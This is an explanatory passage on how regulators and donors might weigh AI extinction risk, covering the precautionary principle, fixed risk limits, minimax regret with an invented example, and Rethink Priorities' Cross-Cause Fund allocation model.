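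The precautionary principle is a looser rule, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) treat it as a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law to argue that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In their view, this duty applies if the risk isn't zero, even without scientific consensus on its probability.

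Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the principle, so this duty is unsettled. A duty to act also doesn't specify how much to do. A government could meet the duty with a $10 million research programme or a worldwide ban, and it has to compare their costs and effects to choose between them.

The law professor John McGinnis uses cost-benefit reasoning to argue against a ban on AI development. He argues that governments couldn't verify a ban, so countries that obeyed it would fall behind those that cheated. Restrictions would also delay AI's benefits, including its help against other dangers. He would rather governments support research on safe AI. These are good reasons to doubt a ban, but they don't count against safety research, which McGinnis and supporters of precaution can both accept.

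### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of hazardous industries often set a maximum risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

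Whether AI already exceeds the limit for the public depends on which estimate of extinction risk a regulator accepts. The superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 20,000 a year is within the limit, but the AI experts' estimate of 1 in 2,500 is above it.

A limit on one person's risk may also be too lenient for a danger that could kill everyone at once. For an accident that kills 50 or more people, the same regulator considers a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 intolerable. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Even the risk from asteroids is higher than that, so regulators can't simply extend the existing rules to extinction.

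Limits in the AI literature are much looser. Gan's hypothetical government caps the hazard at about 1.6% a month for each company, or 17% a year, which is more than 1,700 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The cap is so high because Gan's scenario starts with a 75% risk when development runs at full speed, and a government that enforced the British limit would have to stop development.

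Once a government has set a limit, it needs the cheapest way to comply, which can change the ranking. Option B, the medium-sized institute, lowers the risk by 2 basis points for $300 million and is not the best choice at any threshold. But if the law requires a reduction of 2 basis points and the institute is the only way to get it, option B is the cheapest that complies, because option A achieves too little and option C costs $550 million.

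Limits therefore remove the need for a threshold, but regulators would still need to estimate effects. An inspector can estimate a chemical plant's risk from the failure rates of its valves and pumps, but an estimate of an AI company's risk would depend on the same judgements as a cost-effectiveness ratio.

### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result any available option would have produced. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Gan applies this rule to a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be.

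In this invented example, losses are in trillions of dollars and include both the expected harm from a catastrophe and the cost of delay.

| Option | Loss if research is productive | Loss if it is unproductive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Short pause | 60 | 115 | 20 |
| Long pause | 40 | 130 | 30 |

Three decision rules give different answers from the same estimates. A regulator who uses expected value, and thinks research is as likely to be productive as not, should choose the long pause, which has an average loss of 85. Maximin favours no pause, because its worst loss, 100, is the smallest. But if research turns out to be productive, a regulator who chose no pause will have lost 60 more than with a long pause. Minimax regret favours the short pause, which has the smallest maximum regret, meaning the extra loss from not having chosen the best option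 for the case that occurs.

Minimax regret suits a regulator who wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction and has no basis for probabilities. However, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the regulator could also order a very long pause, with a loss of 10 if research is productive and 160 if it isn't. The largest regret from the short pause then rises to 50, while the largest regret from the long pause stays at 30, so the regulator should switch to the long pause. The result also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and an extreme scenario can determine the result even if it is very unlikely.

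### A fund that combines 14 worldviews

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a model to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities says the model covers eight funds, including one each for AI safety, nuclear weapons policy and biosecurity. At launch, animal welfare received 46% of the money, and global health and catastrophic risks shared the rest. By the fund's first distribution, Rethink Priorities had raised and allocated more than $700,000.

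The model estimates each fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then applies 14 worldviews, which are sets of beliefs about, for example, how much animals and the far future matter and how to treat risk. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a "credence", or degree of belief.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the attitude to risk matters, using scores for an illustrative worldview that gives no weight to animals and a weight of 0.1 to effects more than 500 years away. Under the sceptical attitude, outcomes count in full up to the 97.5th percentile, and beyond that their weight falls rapidly to zero.

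| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when sceptical of extreme benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund's positive score is a small difference between two huge numbers. The extreme benefits that a sceptic discounts contribute about 2.8 × 10³¹, and everything else contributes about −2.7 × 10³¹. If the extreme benefits were about 4% smaller, the fund's score would be negative even for a risk-neutral donor.

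The sceptical attitude also discounts extreme benefits but not extreme harms, so a project equally likely to do a given amount of good or harm would score below zero. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that AI safety grants do harm on balance, though it does show that the fund's ranking depends on a few very favourable simulations.

Giving any meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years from now makes the catastrophic-risk funds' scores enormous, as staff at Rethink Priorities confirm. The biosecurity fund's effects in that period are around 10³² life-years. For a risk-neutral donor, GiveWell could score higher than that fund only if the weight on that period were below about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

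The same problem arises when the model combines worldviews. Suppose a donor has 80% credence in the sceptical attitude and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If $10 million is split in proportion to credence, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. If the model instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, all $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio, because 20% of 10³¹ outweighs every other term in the average. On these scores, Sentinel Bio has the highest average whenever the donor's credence in risk neutrality is above about 4%. The AI fund's average score is positive only when that credence is above about 96%.

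The Cross-Cause Fund limits this by combining several methods, some of which let worldviews bargain over the budget. The fund used nine methods at launch and now uses six, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*. Five of the 14 worldviews, which hold 30% of the total credence, ignore all effects more than 100 years away. The fund therefore never has to spend its whole budget on the far future, but how it divides the money depends heavily on credences that its staff chose after doing research and consulting experts.

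Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that beliefs about animals, risk and the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. Its *Cross-Cause Fund* says that the organisation has less confidence in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation, because that split depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The organisation discloses that it has received grants from several of the funders it recommends.

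Beliefs about AI progress make little difference to how much money goes to AI safety. The launch model cut the cost-effectiveness of every fund outside AI safety by 40% to account for the chance that AI transforms the world or ends it. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, chose that figure after informally asking several people in the field. When a commenter questioned it, he replied that even a 90% cut would not send much more money to AI safety, because a donor must also be willing to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed.
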